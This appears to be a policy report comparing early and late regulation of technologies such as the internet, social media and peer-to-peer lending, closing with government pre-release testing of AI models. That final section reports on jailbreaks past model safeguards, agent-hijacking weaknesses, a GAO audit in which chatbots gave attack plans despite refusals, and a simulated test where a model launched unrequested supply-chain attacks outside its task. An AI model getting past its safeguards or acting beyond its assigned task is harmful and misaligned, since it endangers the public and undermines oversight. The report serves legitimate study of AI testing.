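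One member of the expert committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the epidemic was more certain. This was easy to reverse, since unused vaccine harms nobody. Other officials thought it would be too slow, because in the 1957 pandemic Americans had received only about a quarter of the doses before the disease spread widely. Waiting is low-risk only if the government can act quickly afterwards.

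An expiry date ends a rule unless lawmakers renew it. Suppose, using invented figures, that lawmakers have a 5% chance each year of repealing a mistaken permanent rule, so that it lasts 20 years on average. If the rule instead expires every five years and they renew it half the time, it lasts 10 years on average. But if they also let a good rule lapse 20% of the time it comes up for renewal, that rule lasts only 25 years on average. Expiry dates are therefore most useful where a rule is likely to be wrong, as early rules often are, and where a lapse would not be dangerous.

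Temporary measures can be renewed out of habit. In 1977 Congress blocked a proposed ban on saccharin for 18 months while scientists studied the sweetener. It repeatedly extended the pause, and products carried a warning label until 2000. Swiss voters approved a five-year ban on growing genetically modified crops in 2005. A national research programme later found no harm to health or the environment from the crops, but parliament has extended the ban each time. An expiry date guarantees a vote, but the evidence may not decide it. Requiring a published review before each vote would help, and Hansen and Tickner recommend building re-evaluation into decisions from the start.

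Performance standards limit the harm and leave the design open. Under a noise limit, an aircraft maker can use a better shape, a different height or a new technique without waiting for a new rule. But somebody must be able to measure the harm, which the FAA could not do well in 1973. The FAA's proposal still requires operators to show, by measurement, modelling or other methods, that their booms stay below the limit. When measurement is impossible, a regulator may have to use a cruder rule, but it can specify what evidence would justify replacing that rule. The 1973 rule allowed for such evidence but set no date by which the FAA had to review it.

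Numbers in a rule can also go out of date. If computers double in power every 18 months, the message with a 40-bit key that took Doligez eight days to break in 1995 would have taken similar equipment about a minute in 2015. If officials had tied the limit to the cost of breaking a key, the permitted strength would have risen as computers improved. It would have been safer to put the weak settings in a separate part of the software that engineers could delete when the policy ended.

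Separating a technology's regulator from its promoter affects who notices a mistake. The US Atomic Energy Commission had to make nuclear power succeed as well as make it safe. In hearings that began in 1972, engineers from its own laboratories testified that it had too little evidence that emergency cooling systems would work. Congress split the agency in 1974 and gave responsibility for safety to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Japan kept its nuclear safety agency inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and created an independent regulator only in 2012, the year after the Fukushima accident.

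An independent regulator would not have prevented light water's early lead, which came from the Navy's choice of reactor and the sale of American fuel abroad. Independence also strengthens the incentive to be cautious that Korzekwa sees in regulators. A government that separates regulating a technology from promoting it therefore still needs someone to estimate the losses from that caution and publish the estimate where the regulator has to respond to it.

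## What happened to technologies that governments left alone at first?

Governments regulated supersonic flight and genetically modified crops early, and some of those rules stayed in force after the reasons for them had gone. By contrast, millions of people were using the internet, social media and online lending between individuals before most governments wrote detailed rules for them. American officials deliberately limited regulation of the internet and passed laws to keep it limited.

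### Section 230

In 1995 a New York court considered whether Prodigy, an early online service, was responsible for an anonymous message accusing the investment firm Stratton Oakmont of fraud. The firm had sued Prodigy for $200 million. American law holds a newspaper liable for what it prints, but a bookshop only if it knows that a book is unlawful and keeps selling it. The court treated Prodigy like a newspaper because it had advertised its editorial control over messages. Chander (2014) notes in *How Law Made Silicon Valley* that other companies could escape this liability by giving up editorial control altogether. The ruling therefore favoured services that removed nothing over those that tried to remove abuse.

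Congress reversed the ruling in 1996 with Section 230, a short passage in a law mainly about keeping indecent material away from children. It bars anyone from treating an online service as the publisher of material that someone else wrote. The following year, in *Zeran v. America Online*, a federal appeals court decided that online services don't have the bookshop's duty either. Someone had posted advertisements with Kenneth Zeran's telephone number, offering T-shirts that mocked the victims of the Oklahoma City bombing, and he received a stream of threatening calls. The court reasoned that if each complaint exposed a company to a lawsuit, the company would delete messages whether or not the complaints were true.

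Section 230 doesn't cover copyright. A separate 1998 law protects websites from copyright claims if they remove material when its owner complains and ban repeat offenders. So an American website could usually ignore a complaint about a lie, but it risked liability if it ignored one about a pirated song. Section 230 also protected websites from some claims over offline harm. In 2008 an appeals court relied on it to reject a negligence claim against the social network MySpace after a man assaulted a 14-year-old girl who had met him through the site.

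### Choosing not to regulate

In July 1997 the White House published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which set out the policy behind such laws. Its first principle was that "the private sector should lead". The framework predicted that technology would change so fast that rules, especially those about a particular technology, would be out of date by the time governments enacted them. President Clinton directed federal agencies to follow its principles (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 1997).

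The framework's reasoning resembles Callander's argument about political lock-in, applied to governments instead of companies. Officials wanted other countries to agree quickly to keep online trade free of tariffs, before any country imposed them and "vested interests" formed to defend them. They expected online sales to reach tens of billions of dollars by 2000, so the tariffs they feared would have raised little revenue at first but been hard to remove later.

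Officials thought it was too soon to write detailed rules for electronic payments and preferred to monitor experiments case by case, but they accepted that government might later have to protect consumers and keep payment systems sound.

Chander counts six federal laws about the internet between 1996 and 2000. Besides Section 230 and the copyright law, they included a ban on special internet taxes and a law that made electronic signatures valid. He calls the result a "cobbled industrial policy" because Congress, the courts and the White House sometimes worked toward different ends. The federal government therefore gave the internet a lot of early attention, most of it meant to remove legal risks for companies.

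Privacy was one area where officials held back. In 1995 a government task force proposed that companies tell users how they would use personal information and ask for consent, but it left this voluntary. Congress made an exception for children with a 1998 law that, from 2000, required websites to get a parent's permission before collecting information from a child under 13. Most large sites responded by banning younger children, who could still join by entering a false year of birth. Sites had no duty to check ages and were responsible only if they actually knew a child was under 13. Chander cites a 2011 estimate that 7.5 million children under 13 were using Facebook. The law's most lasting effect may be that 13 became the usual minimum age on social networks around the world.

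### Did the law make Silicon Valley?

Chander, a law professor, argues that these choices explain why American companies came to dominate the internet. Investors would hesitate to fund a website if a single lawsuit over its users' posts could shut it down. American law removed most of that risk, while companies elsewhere still faced it.

The European Union also protected websites, under a directive of 2000, but a site could lose its protection once it knew about unlawful material. In 2011 the EU's highest court ruled that the auction site eBay could be liable for sales of goods that infringed L'Oréal's trademarks if it had played an active part in them. A year earlier an American court had mostly sided with eBay in a similar case brought by the jeweller Tiffany. South Korea's Supreme Court went further in 2009, when it held four web portals liable for defamatory posts about one man and said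 they should have removed such posts even without a complaint. The largest award was about $5,700, but a site with millions of users could face many such claims. An Italian court convicted Google executives in 2010 over a video of people bullying a disabled child, but an appeal court overturned the convictions nearly three years later.

One of Chander's examples is unusually good evidence that a law can change a product. In 2011, Netflix let customers share what they watched on Facebook in 44 of the 45 countries where it operated, all but the United States. A 1988 US law, passed after a newspaper obtained a judge's video rental records, required a customer's permission each time a company disclosed a rental, with damages of at least $2,500 per violation. One violation for each of Netflix's 20 million American subscribers would have cost $50 billion, more than twice what the company was worth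 in early 2014. The company and the product were the same everywhere, so the law is by far the most likely reason for the difference. Congress later amended the law to let customers give permission in advance.

The case for Section 230 is weaker because it applied to the whole United States at once, and America differed from Europe and Asia in many other ways. Chander argues that the usual explanations for Silicon Valley, such as its universities, its venture capital and California's refusal to enforce non-compete agreements, explain why California did better than Boston but not why America did better than other countries. Some rival explanations do account for the difference between countries. *Silicon Valley*, a Los Angeles Review of Books review of a history by Margaret O'Mara, stresses the role of federal money in building up the region. American companies also had a huge home market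 with one main language. *The Legal and Institutional Foundations of Silicon Valley's Technological Innovation* (Stone, 2021) reviews the research and finds four major factors, including business culture and close ties with universities.

American companies also had to obey European law when they served Europeans. Chander asks whether a European company could have launched Facebook's News Feed, which in 2006 began showing users their friends' activity without asking permission first. But Facebook offered the same feature in Europe, and European regulators did not stop it. Something other than the text of the law must therefore explain the difference between American and European companies, perhaps investors' fears or regulators finding local companies easier to reach. China is also a problem for his argument. Tencent and Alibaba became giants even though Chinese law makes platforms answer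 for what users post, but the government helped them by blocking many foreign competitors.

Comparing services within the United States gives Chander some support. Section 230 left out copyright, and American courts held several file-sharing services, including Napster, liable for their users' piracy. Services that hosted reviews, auctions and personal profiles mostly survived their lawsuits. Liability could therefore shut down an American internet business, and Section 230 probably helped those that depended on users' posts. It is less likely to explain American leadership in general, since Amazon, Yahoo and eBay all began before it passed in 1996. Chander, whose research Google partly funded, acknowledges that the public gave up some privacy and some protection against harm in exchange for this growth.

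### Was there a missed chance to secure the internet?

Critics of early restraint also blame it for the internet's poor security. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested after vetoing an AI safety bill in 2024, uses the internet to argue that early design choices are hard to undo. According to the report, engineers designed the first protocols, the rules by which computers exchange data, for a small community whose members trusted one another. Those protocols remained in use when the public came online.

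The paper's main example is the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released it in 1988, apparently to count the machines on the internet. He lost control of it, and within a day it had infected 5–10% of them. According to the paper, researchers had identified the weaknesses decades earlier. It cites a 1976 article that recorded 339 computer crimes, with an average loss of $544,000, and attributed poor security to the complexity of operating systems. Officials prosecuted Morris but left the weaknesses in place, and according to the paper, it was too late to secure the internet's foundations by the time it became commercial.

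They put the cost at millions of dollars a year, but in the next sentence they estimate consumers' losses at 0.9–4.1% of GDP. That would be $270 billion to $1.2 trillion a year in an economy of about $30 trillion, so the two figures can't describe the same thing. Neither shows how much of the loss better protocols would have prevented, since many online crimes work by tricking people.

The Internet Governance Project, a group of internet policy researchers, replied to the draft that no such opportunity existed. The group dates the supposed opportunity to about 1975, six years before engineers defined the internet protocol and fifteen before the network opened to the public. There were no smartphones then and hardly any personal computers, and one company, Bell, ran most American telephones. The 1976 article concerned operating systems, so a regulator acting on it would have had to control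 how companies built computers as well as networks. "Decades earlier" than 1988 would mean 1968 at the latest, before the internet protocol existed. The group accuses the writers of projecting today's knowledge into the past, and thinks nobody can usefully act more than three or four years ahead of such a technology.

It also argues that government control would have made things worse, because telephone companies would have protected their revenue, copyright owners would have tried to limit copying, and authoritarian governments would have pressed for censorship. Its example is OSI, a set of networking standards that governments and telephone companies backed in the 1980s. The United States required federal agencies to buy equipment that supported OSI, but the internet's simpler protocols won anyway. This shows that governments can back the wrong design, but also that official backing doesn't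 always lock a design in.

Some of the internet's security risks were known early. In 1973 the engineer Robert Metcalfe warned users of ARPANET, the internet's predecessor, that outsiders were getting in through weak passwords. Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's protocols, has said that he worked with the National Security Agency on a secure version in the mid-1970s but couldn't share the technology because it was secret. So the government itself made at least one choice that weakened security, for the same reason that it later limited exports of encryption.

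But encrypting messages or designing a better protocol wouldn't have stopped the Morris worm. It guessed passwords and exploited mistakes in particular programs, one of which had a testing feature that should have been switched off. Companies needed to write software more carefully and fix mistakes quickly, and governments could have encouraged that at any time.

In 1988, the US government could have set security conditions for connecting to the internet's main American backbone, which it paid for until 1995. The network was still small, and everyone involved had just seen what a worm could do. Instead, the Defense Department funded a centre at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate responses to attacks. Even strict conditions might have achieved little once Microsoft and others were selling software to millions of homes.

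The final report came out in June 2025, after more than 60 comments on the March draft. It lists the main criticisms, including that AI companies are more open than tobacco companies were, and that the historical cases show policy successes but not failures. It doesn't list or answer the objection about hindsight. The final account of the internet omits two phrases that the Internet Governance Project quoted from the draft, which described the worm as a "catastrophic event" that "could have been avoided". It keeps the claims about a missed opportunity and about weaknesses known for decades. The report acknowledges that developers can test an AI system in isolation and control its release more easily than anyone could control the internet. Early action on AI is therefore more practical, but the internet is a weaker guide to what such action can achieve.

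### Social media before the rules

Facebook opened to anyone aged 13 or over in 2006, and by 2012 it had a billion users. The EU adopted its Digital Services Act ten years later, in October 2022. Britain passed its Online Safety Act in October 2023, and the duties that protect children from harmful content took effect in July 2025.

The EU law places the heaviest duties on platforms with at least 45 million users a month in the EU. They must assess the risks their services create, pay for independent audits, give researchers access to data, and offer a version of the feed that doesn't rely on profiling. The law also bars all platforms from showing children advertisements based on profiling. The British law requires platforms to protect children from material such as pornography and the promotion of suicide, and to use effective age checks for the most harmful kinds. Fines can reach 6% of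 worldwide turnover under the EU law and 10% under the British one.

Australia went further and set a minimum age of 16 for holding accounts on large platforms. Since 10 December 2025, platforms that don't take reasonable steps to enforce it have faced fines of up to A$49.5 million. Unlike the American law of 1998, the Australian law doesn't let companies rely only on the age a user types in. In January 2026 the country's online safety regulator said platforms had closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, more than two for every Australian aged 10 to 15. This figure doesn't show how many children stopped using social media, because one child may hold several accounts and open another under a false age.

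In the United States, the courts have moved faster than Congress. Lawyers avoided Section 230 by suing over the platforms' design, such as endless scrolling and autoplay, instead of users' posts. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and Google's YouTube negligent in the case of a young woman who had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. It awarded her $6 million in total. The same week a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about children's safety. The companies said they would appeal.

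Gans argues that governments should let people adopt a technology quickly and make companies pay for harm afterwards. For most of the history of social media, American law did only the first, because Section 230 blocked many of the lawsuits that would have made companies pay.

### How much harm to the young?

Some harms of social media are well established. Adults use it to groom children and to blackmail them with sexual images. Some children see a lot of material about self-harm, and in 2022 a British coroner found that such material had contributed to the death of Molly Russell, who was 14. Meta's researchers reported in 2019 that Instagram made body image worse for one in three teenage girls who already felt bad about their bodies. Meta did not publish the finding, which became public when an employee, Frances Haugen, leaked it in 2021.

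Researchers disagree about whether social media caused the wider decline in teenagers' mental health. Among American high-school girls, the share who reported persistent sadness or hopelessness rose from 36% in 2011 to 57% in 2021, while smartphones and social media spread. Over the same period, the pandemic began and teenagers' willingness to talk about their feelings changed. In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the differences in their well-being.

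A small average effect can hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose social media makes one teenager in fifty worse off by a full standard deviation (a measure of how widely people differ) and has no effect on the rest. The average would fall by only 0.02 standard deviations, which few surveys could detect, but in a country with 10 million teenagers, 200,000 would be much worse off.

Experiments give better evidence about cause than surveys do. In 2018, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid American adults to leave Facebook for four weeks, and the participants' well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations. But the experiment can't show what would happen if everybody left, because someone who leaves while others stay may miss events that friends arrange online and still lives among people who use the platform.

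Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin came closer to answering that question by studying Facebook's spread across American colleges. Facebook opened to the colleges in groups between 2004 and 2006, so they could run a difference-in-differences study, comparing changes in students' mental health at colleges that had Facebook with changes at colleges still waiting for it. Facebook's arrival raised the share of students reporting severe depression by about 7% and anxiety disorders by about 20%. These are relative increases, so a 20% rise would take a rate of 10% to 12%. The study is strong evidence that a social network can harm a whole group, but it covers only college students and an early version of Facebook that had no videos or smartphone app.

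In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that the research did not show that social media changed adolescents' health across the whole population. The same year, the Surgeon General warned that social media could not yet be called safe enough for children. Both statements can be true, and the policy that follows from them depends on who has the burden of proof. Companies have it for new drugs, as the thalidomide case showed, but for social media it fell mostly on those who suspected harm. The platforms also held much of the data that would have settled the question.

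Australia's social media age limit may provide better evidence because it applies to whole groups of friends at once. Researchers could compare Australian teenagers with those in similar countries before and after December 2025. However, other governments are considering similar limits, which would leave fewer countries for comparison.

### Did late rules change the platforms?

Late rules have changed parts of the platforms' design. The clearest case is TikTok Lite, a version of the app that let users earn vouchers for watching videos. TikTok launched the scheme in France and Spain in April 2024 without first doing the risk assessment that the Digital Services Act requires. The European Commission opened an investigation that month and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok stopped them within days, and in August it made a binding promise to keep them out of the EU. Because TikTok retreated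 so quickly after a specific threat, the threat was almost certainly the cause.

A British code on children's data probably had a wider effect. It required online services to give children strong privacy settings by default, and companies had until September 2021 to comply. That summer Instagram began making new accounts for under-16s private by default, TikTok stopped sending younger users notifications late in the evening, and YouTube turned off autoplay for under-18s. The companies generally didn't cite the code, and they also faced pressure in Congress, but the timing of the changes and their close match with the code's requirements make it a likely cause. Several of the changes applied worldwide, so a comparison between Britain and other countries would not have shown them.

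The basic design has changed less. The main platforms still earn most of their money from advertising and rank posts largely by how likely people are to watch or respond. In February 2026, more than three years after the EU adopted the relevant law, the Commission reached a preliminary view that TikTok's endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications broke it by encouraging compulsive use. Turning off autoplay for teenagers takes a software update, so technical lock-in does little to explain why the change came late. The larger obstacle is that platforms make money from the time people spend on them, which fits Callander's account of resistance better than Collingridge's account of expensive engineering.

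This weakens the claim that governments could act only at the start, but it does not weaken the case for earlier study. The 2021 changes cost companies little and could have come ten years earlier. A 2012 requirement that large platforms share data with researchers would not have restricted speech or features, and it might have narrowed the current dispute about harm.

### Two approaches to online lending

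Online lending shows how delayed regulation can harm customers whose savings are at risk. A lending platform charges a fee to match investors with people or small businesses that want to borrow. If a borrower fails to repay, the investor bears the loss, whereas a bank bears the loss on its own loans. The platform therefore earns money from arranging loans whether or not they are repaid.

Britain's first peer-to-peer lending platform, Zopa, opened in 2005, and China's first opened in 2007. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority began regulating the industry in April 2014. China assigned responsibility to its banking regulator in 2015 and issued detailed rules in August 2016. The two countries waited about equally long, but China's industry grew much larger in that time. British platforms lent about £480 million in 2013, while Chinese platforms had about 440 billion yuan (£46 billion) of loans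 outstanding at the end of 2015.

Many Chinese peer-to-peer lending platforms had gone beyond matching lenders with borrowers. They guaranteed investors' money, pooled it, or paid earlier investors with money from new ones. Ezubao, which collapsed around the end of 2015, had taken more than 50 billion yuan from about 900,000 people, and one of its executives said that 95% of its listed projects were fake. The 2016 rules banned guarantees and pooling, required platforms to keep customers' money in a bank, and limited how much one person could borrow. Platforms failed in large numbers in 2018 as nervous investors tried to withdraw their money. The government gave up on fixing the industry and closed the remaining platforms.

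| | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| First platform | 2007 | 2005 |
| Dedicated regulation | 2015–16 | 2014 |
| Platforms at the peak | about 5,000 | dozens |
| Money affected | over 800 billion yuan still owed to investors in August 2020 | about £240 million of loans outstanding at two failed platforms |
| Outcome | no platforms left by November 2020 | the three largest closed to ordinary investors by 2022 |

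The Chinese debt came to about 570 yuan (£63) for each person in the country, compared with less than £4 a person for the two British failures. Both figures overstate the final losses, because investors recovered some of the money, and the British figure leaves out smaller failures. These problems are too small to explain the gap.

Timing is only one possible cause of the difference between China and Britain. Chinese savers earned little on bank deposits and had few other investments, and small businesses struggled to borrow from state banks, so both had more reason to use the platforms. Much of what Ezubao did was fraud, which was already a crime, so better policing might have helped as much as new rules. Three British platforms founded a trade association in 2011 that asked the government for regulation, partly because official approval would reassure customers. But many of China's thousands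 of platforms could not have passed an honest inspection.

British regulation also had failures. In 2018 the lending platform Collateral collapsed after the FCA found that it lacked the permission it needed to operate. Lendy, which financed property developers, received full authorisation in July 2018 and went bankrupt ten months later with about £160 million of loans outstanding, more than half of them in default. FundingSecure failed in October 2019 with about £80 million outstanding. Investors may have taken the FCA's approval as a sign that the loans were safe, although it meant only that the company had met certain conditions. In December 2019 the FCA barred new investors from putting more than 10% of their savings and investments into loans on these platforms unless they had taken financial advice or had enough experience.

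Zopa, RateSetter and Funding Circle, Britain's three largest platforms, then stopped taking money from ordinary investors and turned to banks, large institutions or their own deposits. Early regulation therefore didn't preserve the original idea of ordinary people lending to one another in either country. In Britain, regulation probably made the shift away from that idea slower and much cheaper.

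### The sandbox

In 2016 the FCA began letting new financial companies try out products under supervision, in a scheme it calls a regulatory sandbox. A company applies with a plan, agrees on safeguards and a limited number of real customers, and tests its product for a few months with an official assigned to the case. The FCA accepted 50 of the 146 companies that applied in the first two rounds.

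The economists Giulio Cornelli, Sebastian Doerr and colleagues found that companies raised about 15% more capital after entering the sandbox. Their chance of raising any money rose by about 50%, for example from 10% to 15%. Companies in the sandbox were also more likely to survive and to obtain patents.

The FCA picks promising applicants, so a simple comparison with rejected companies would mislead. Because the FCA admitted companies in groups at different times, the economists instead compared those already in the sandbox with similar ones that entered later. This removes much of the selection problem but not all, because a company may apply just when it is ready to raise money. They also found signs that the scheme worked by giving investors more information and reducing the cost of dealing with regulation. This fits the research on medical devices, where testing helped to sell products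 that buyers would otherwise have distrusted.

Investors may have moved money to these companies from companies outside the sandbox. In that case, the estimate would be too high, and the industry as a whole might not have raised more capital. The study measured money raised, survival and patents, but not whether customers got better or safer products. Lendy's investors would have cared most about safety, and a company can raise plenty of capital while selling something that later harms its customers.

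## What have government tests of AI models before release changed so far?

Government testers have found flaws in the safeguards of at least two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, which say they fixed them. But the largest changes of 2026, including OpenAI's pauses in training, mostly followed accidents and the companies' own tests. AI developers let governments test their models before release but don't need anyone's permission to release them, whereas companies in Britain's regulatory sandbox needed the regulator's permission to sell anything.

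Two public bodies do most of this testing. The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of Britain's science and technology department, dates from November 2023. Its American counterpart in the Commerce Department is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the government renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026.

### How a test works

CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, for a total of five American developers. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that companies had not yet released, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an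 announcement from its parent agency, NIST.

A test begins when a developer gives officials access to a model, often a version with its safeguards reduced or removed. If an ordinary chatbot won't explain how to break into a computer, officials can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or was trained to refuse. They can find out by testing the unprotected version. Anthropic went further, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). It gave CAISI and AISI versions ranging from unprotected to fully protected, early prototypes of its safeguards, internal documents about known weaknesses, and live scores from the programs that decide whether to block a request.

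Officials measure what a model can do by setting it tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer system, and comparing its success rate with those of earlier models. They test its safeguards by looking for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting the model that get past them. A universal jailbreak works for a wide range of forbidden requests, so it is the most serious kind.

The length of access matters because models don't behave the same way every time. If a model does something dangerous in 2% of attempts, testers who run it 50 times have a 36% chance of missing it, while 300 runs would cut that chance to about 0.2%. Testers with only a few days may have to choose between running one test 300 times and running six different tests 50 times each.

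AI agents, which carry out many steps without human prompting, are harder to test than chatbots. In the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor points out that earlier methods checked only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight, so they would miss a serious mistake made along the way.

The testers report what they find to the developer, which decides what to do about it. In the United States, experts from other agencies can take part and give feedback through a task force that CAISI convenes. Some of the work can happen in classified settings. The public learns only what the testers or the developer choose to publish.

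Neither body can hold up a release as the FDA held up thalidomide, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) has not asked for that power. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI says it is not seeking to mandate requirements for developers.

### The June 2026 order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It created a second testing route, which covers only hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, uses a classified test to decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such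 as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps to choose these partners.

The 30 days are the period before a model's release to partners, so officials could see it long before ordinary users do. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The order also prohibits using these provisions to create a compulsory licence for AI models.

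CAISI has no central role in this arrangement. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75* says the order divided testing among several national security organisations, reportedly because some officials wanted traditional security agencies to take charge. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House announced on 3 August that it had finished designing the scheme, and that an official said it had met its deadline. But *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported the next day that officials did not disclose the document, the measurements or the starting date.

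There are good reasons to keep a hacking test secret, since publishing it would help developers train for it and might help attackers. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the test. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that the order gives no criteria for becoming a trusted partner. It proposes that research centres with federal funding, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards, because they don't depend on AI developers for money. These centres would still not be fully independent of the government, since they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

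### Who tests first

One government's access to models before release can limit another's. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cites a Politico report that Washington had asked to test new models before Britain does. Britain's AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra but did not get Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, the second model Anthropic had declined to submit within a month.

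Britain's place in the queue matters because American officials publish less, so a delay in British testing also delays what the public learns. A developer in a hurry to release a model may not leave time for a second government to test it. Britain set up AISI before most countries had anything like it, but nearly all the companies it most wants to examine are American, and its access depends on their goodwill and the US government's.

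### Flaws that companies fixed

The best-documented effect of government testing is on safeguards. Before releasing models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic let CAISI and AISI test several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers on them. These classifiers are separate programs that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests and answers. The testers found several ways past them. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses and improved its detection to address others. One attack exposed such a general problem that the company restructured its safeguards instead of just blocking that attack.

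In a similar account, also from September 2025, OpenAI wrote that CAISI had found two previously unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Combined with another technique, the weaknesses let an attacker take control about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. AISI had sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports about safeguards against biological misuse.

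The companies giving these accounts have a reason to praise the officials they work with, and they chose which flaws to describe. Still, a company gains little by admitting that outsiders got past its defences. Anthropic also names a specific finding as the reason for a specific redesign, which comes close to passing Collier's "smoking gun" test of evidence.

It is harder to know whether someone else would have found the flaws anyway. Anthropic also rewards members of the public for reporting weaknesses, and says that specialist teams find the subtler ones. Government testers had the company's internal documents and live scores, which ordinary attackers lack, so they could find flaws that criminals might never have discovered. The number of fixes therefore overstates the harm that the tests prevented. Testing also continued after release, and CAISI found the two ChatGPT Agent weaknesses in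 a product that customers were already using.

Safeguards have become harder to bypass. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compared two models released six months apart. AISI's experts needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than seven hours in the later one, though they found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested. Government testing may have contributed to the improvement, but companies were also investing heavily in safeguards for their own reasons, and there are no similar companies without government testing to compare them with.

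A US audit found that the safeguards on public AI models could still be bypassed. In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, secretly tested the public versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, all four gave information that could help someone carry out an attack, each within 12 hours. Outside experts judged the attack plans workable. Every service refused requests, removed information or suspended the account at some point, but the auditors got past the safeguards each time.

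Anthropic and OpenAI had been working with CAISI for well over a year by then, while Google and xAI signed their agreements only that May. All four failed, but this is weak evidence about whether the agreements helped, because the auditors ran only one test on each service and didn't reveal which service had produced which plan. Measuring whether a workable plan gave people extra help would also require comparing the answers with what the same people could find through a search engine.

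### Two launches in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, a week after the executive order. In the weeks before, the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Three days after the release, the government used its export control powers to bar all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version that had fewer safeguards and was open only to a few partners. Anthropic had no quick way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

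The government's own tests don't seem to have prompted the controls on Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the decision to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests from programmers. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days.

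Anthropic says that eight other models, some of them much weaker, could produce the same demonstration. If so, anyone who wanted this help could have got it elsewhere, and the suspension prevented little. Anthropic also reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. However, the company was defending its own product, and the letter ordering the suspension gave no details of the government's concern. Officials may have worried less about this technique than about what else might get past the safeguards. The Center for AI Safety argues that if people could easily get past Fable's safeguards, the model might pose the sort of national security risk that would justify government action against any other technology.

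CAISI and AISI can't block a model, but another part of the American government can suspend one within days, without first publishing any evidence. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, also wants a settled process for receiving jailbreak reports, judging their severity and choosing a response. Anthropic has since begun to draft a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score very low on added ability.

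Two weeks after the Fable suspension, OpenAI limited the launch of its new model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the model went first to about 20 companies approved by the government. OpenAI describes the government's role more mildly, saying it showed officials its plans and the model's capabilities, started with a small group at their request, and gave them the participants' names. It planned a general release within weeks.

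The government requested the limited launch, but no published test result explains why. In OpenAI's own tests, the strongest version, Sol, did not reach the company's highest danger level for hacking. Fortune (2026) reports that the model found the beginnings of an attack on the Firefox and Chrome browsers but did not produce a working one. OpenAI had also used 700,000 hours of chip time to search for weaknesses. Fortune links the limited launch to the June order, whose testing scheme officials were still designing.

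OpenAI was legally free to refuse, but the government had just taken a competitor's product off the market. That made refusing risky, which is probably part of why the request worked. Government attention clearly changed both launches, but it is much less clear whether government testing changed either.

### What the public has learned

Testing can also show the public how capable these systems are. In late 2024 the two bodies jointly published the results of their tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. On 40 publicly available hacking challenges, o1 solved 45%, compared with 35% for the best earlier model. Anyone could use the results to see how fast the models were improving and compare the results with the developers' own claims.

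AISI has continued to publish test results. In September 2026, The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* reported its results for a pre-release version of Astra. With OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off, the model carried out a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were outside the assigned task. The test was a simulation, so it harmed nobody, but it revealed a tendency that a test of final answers would miss.

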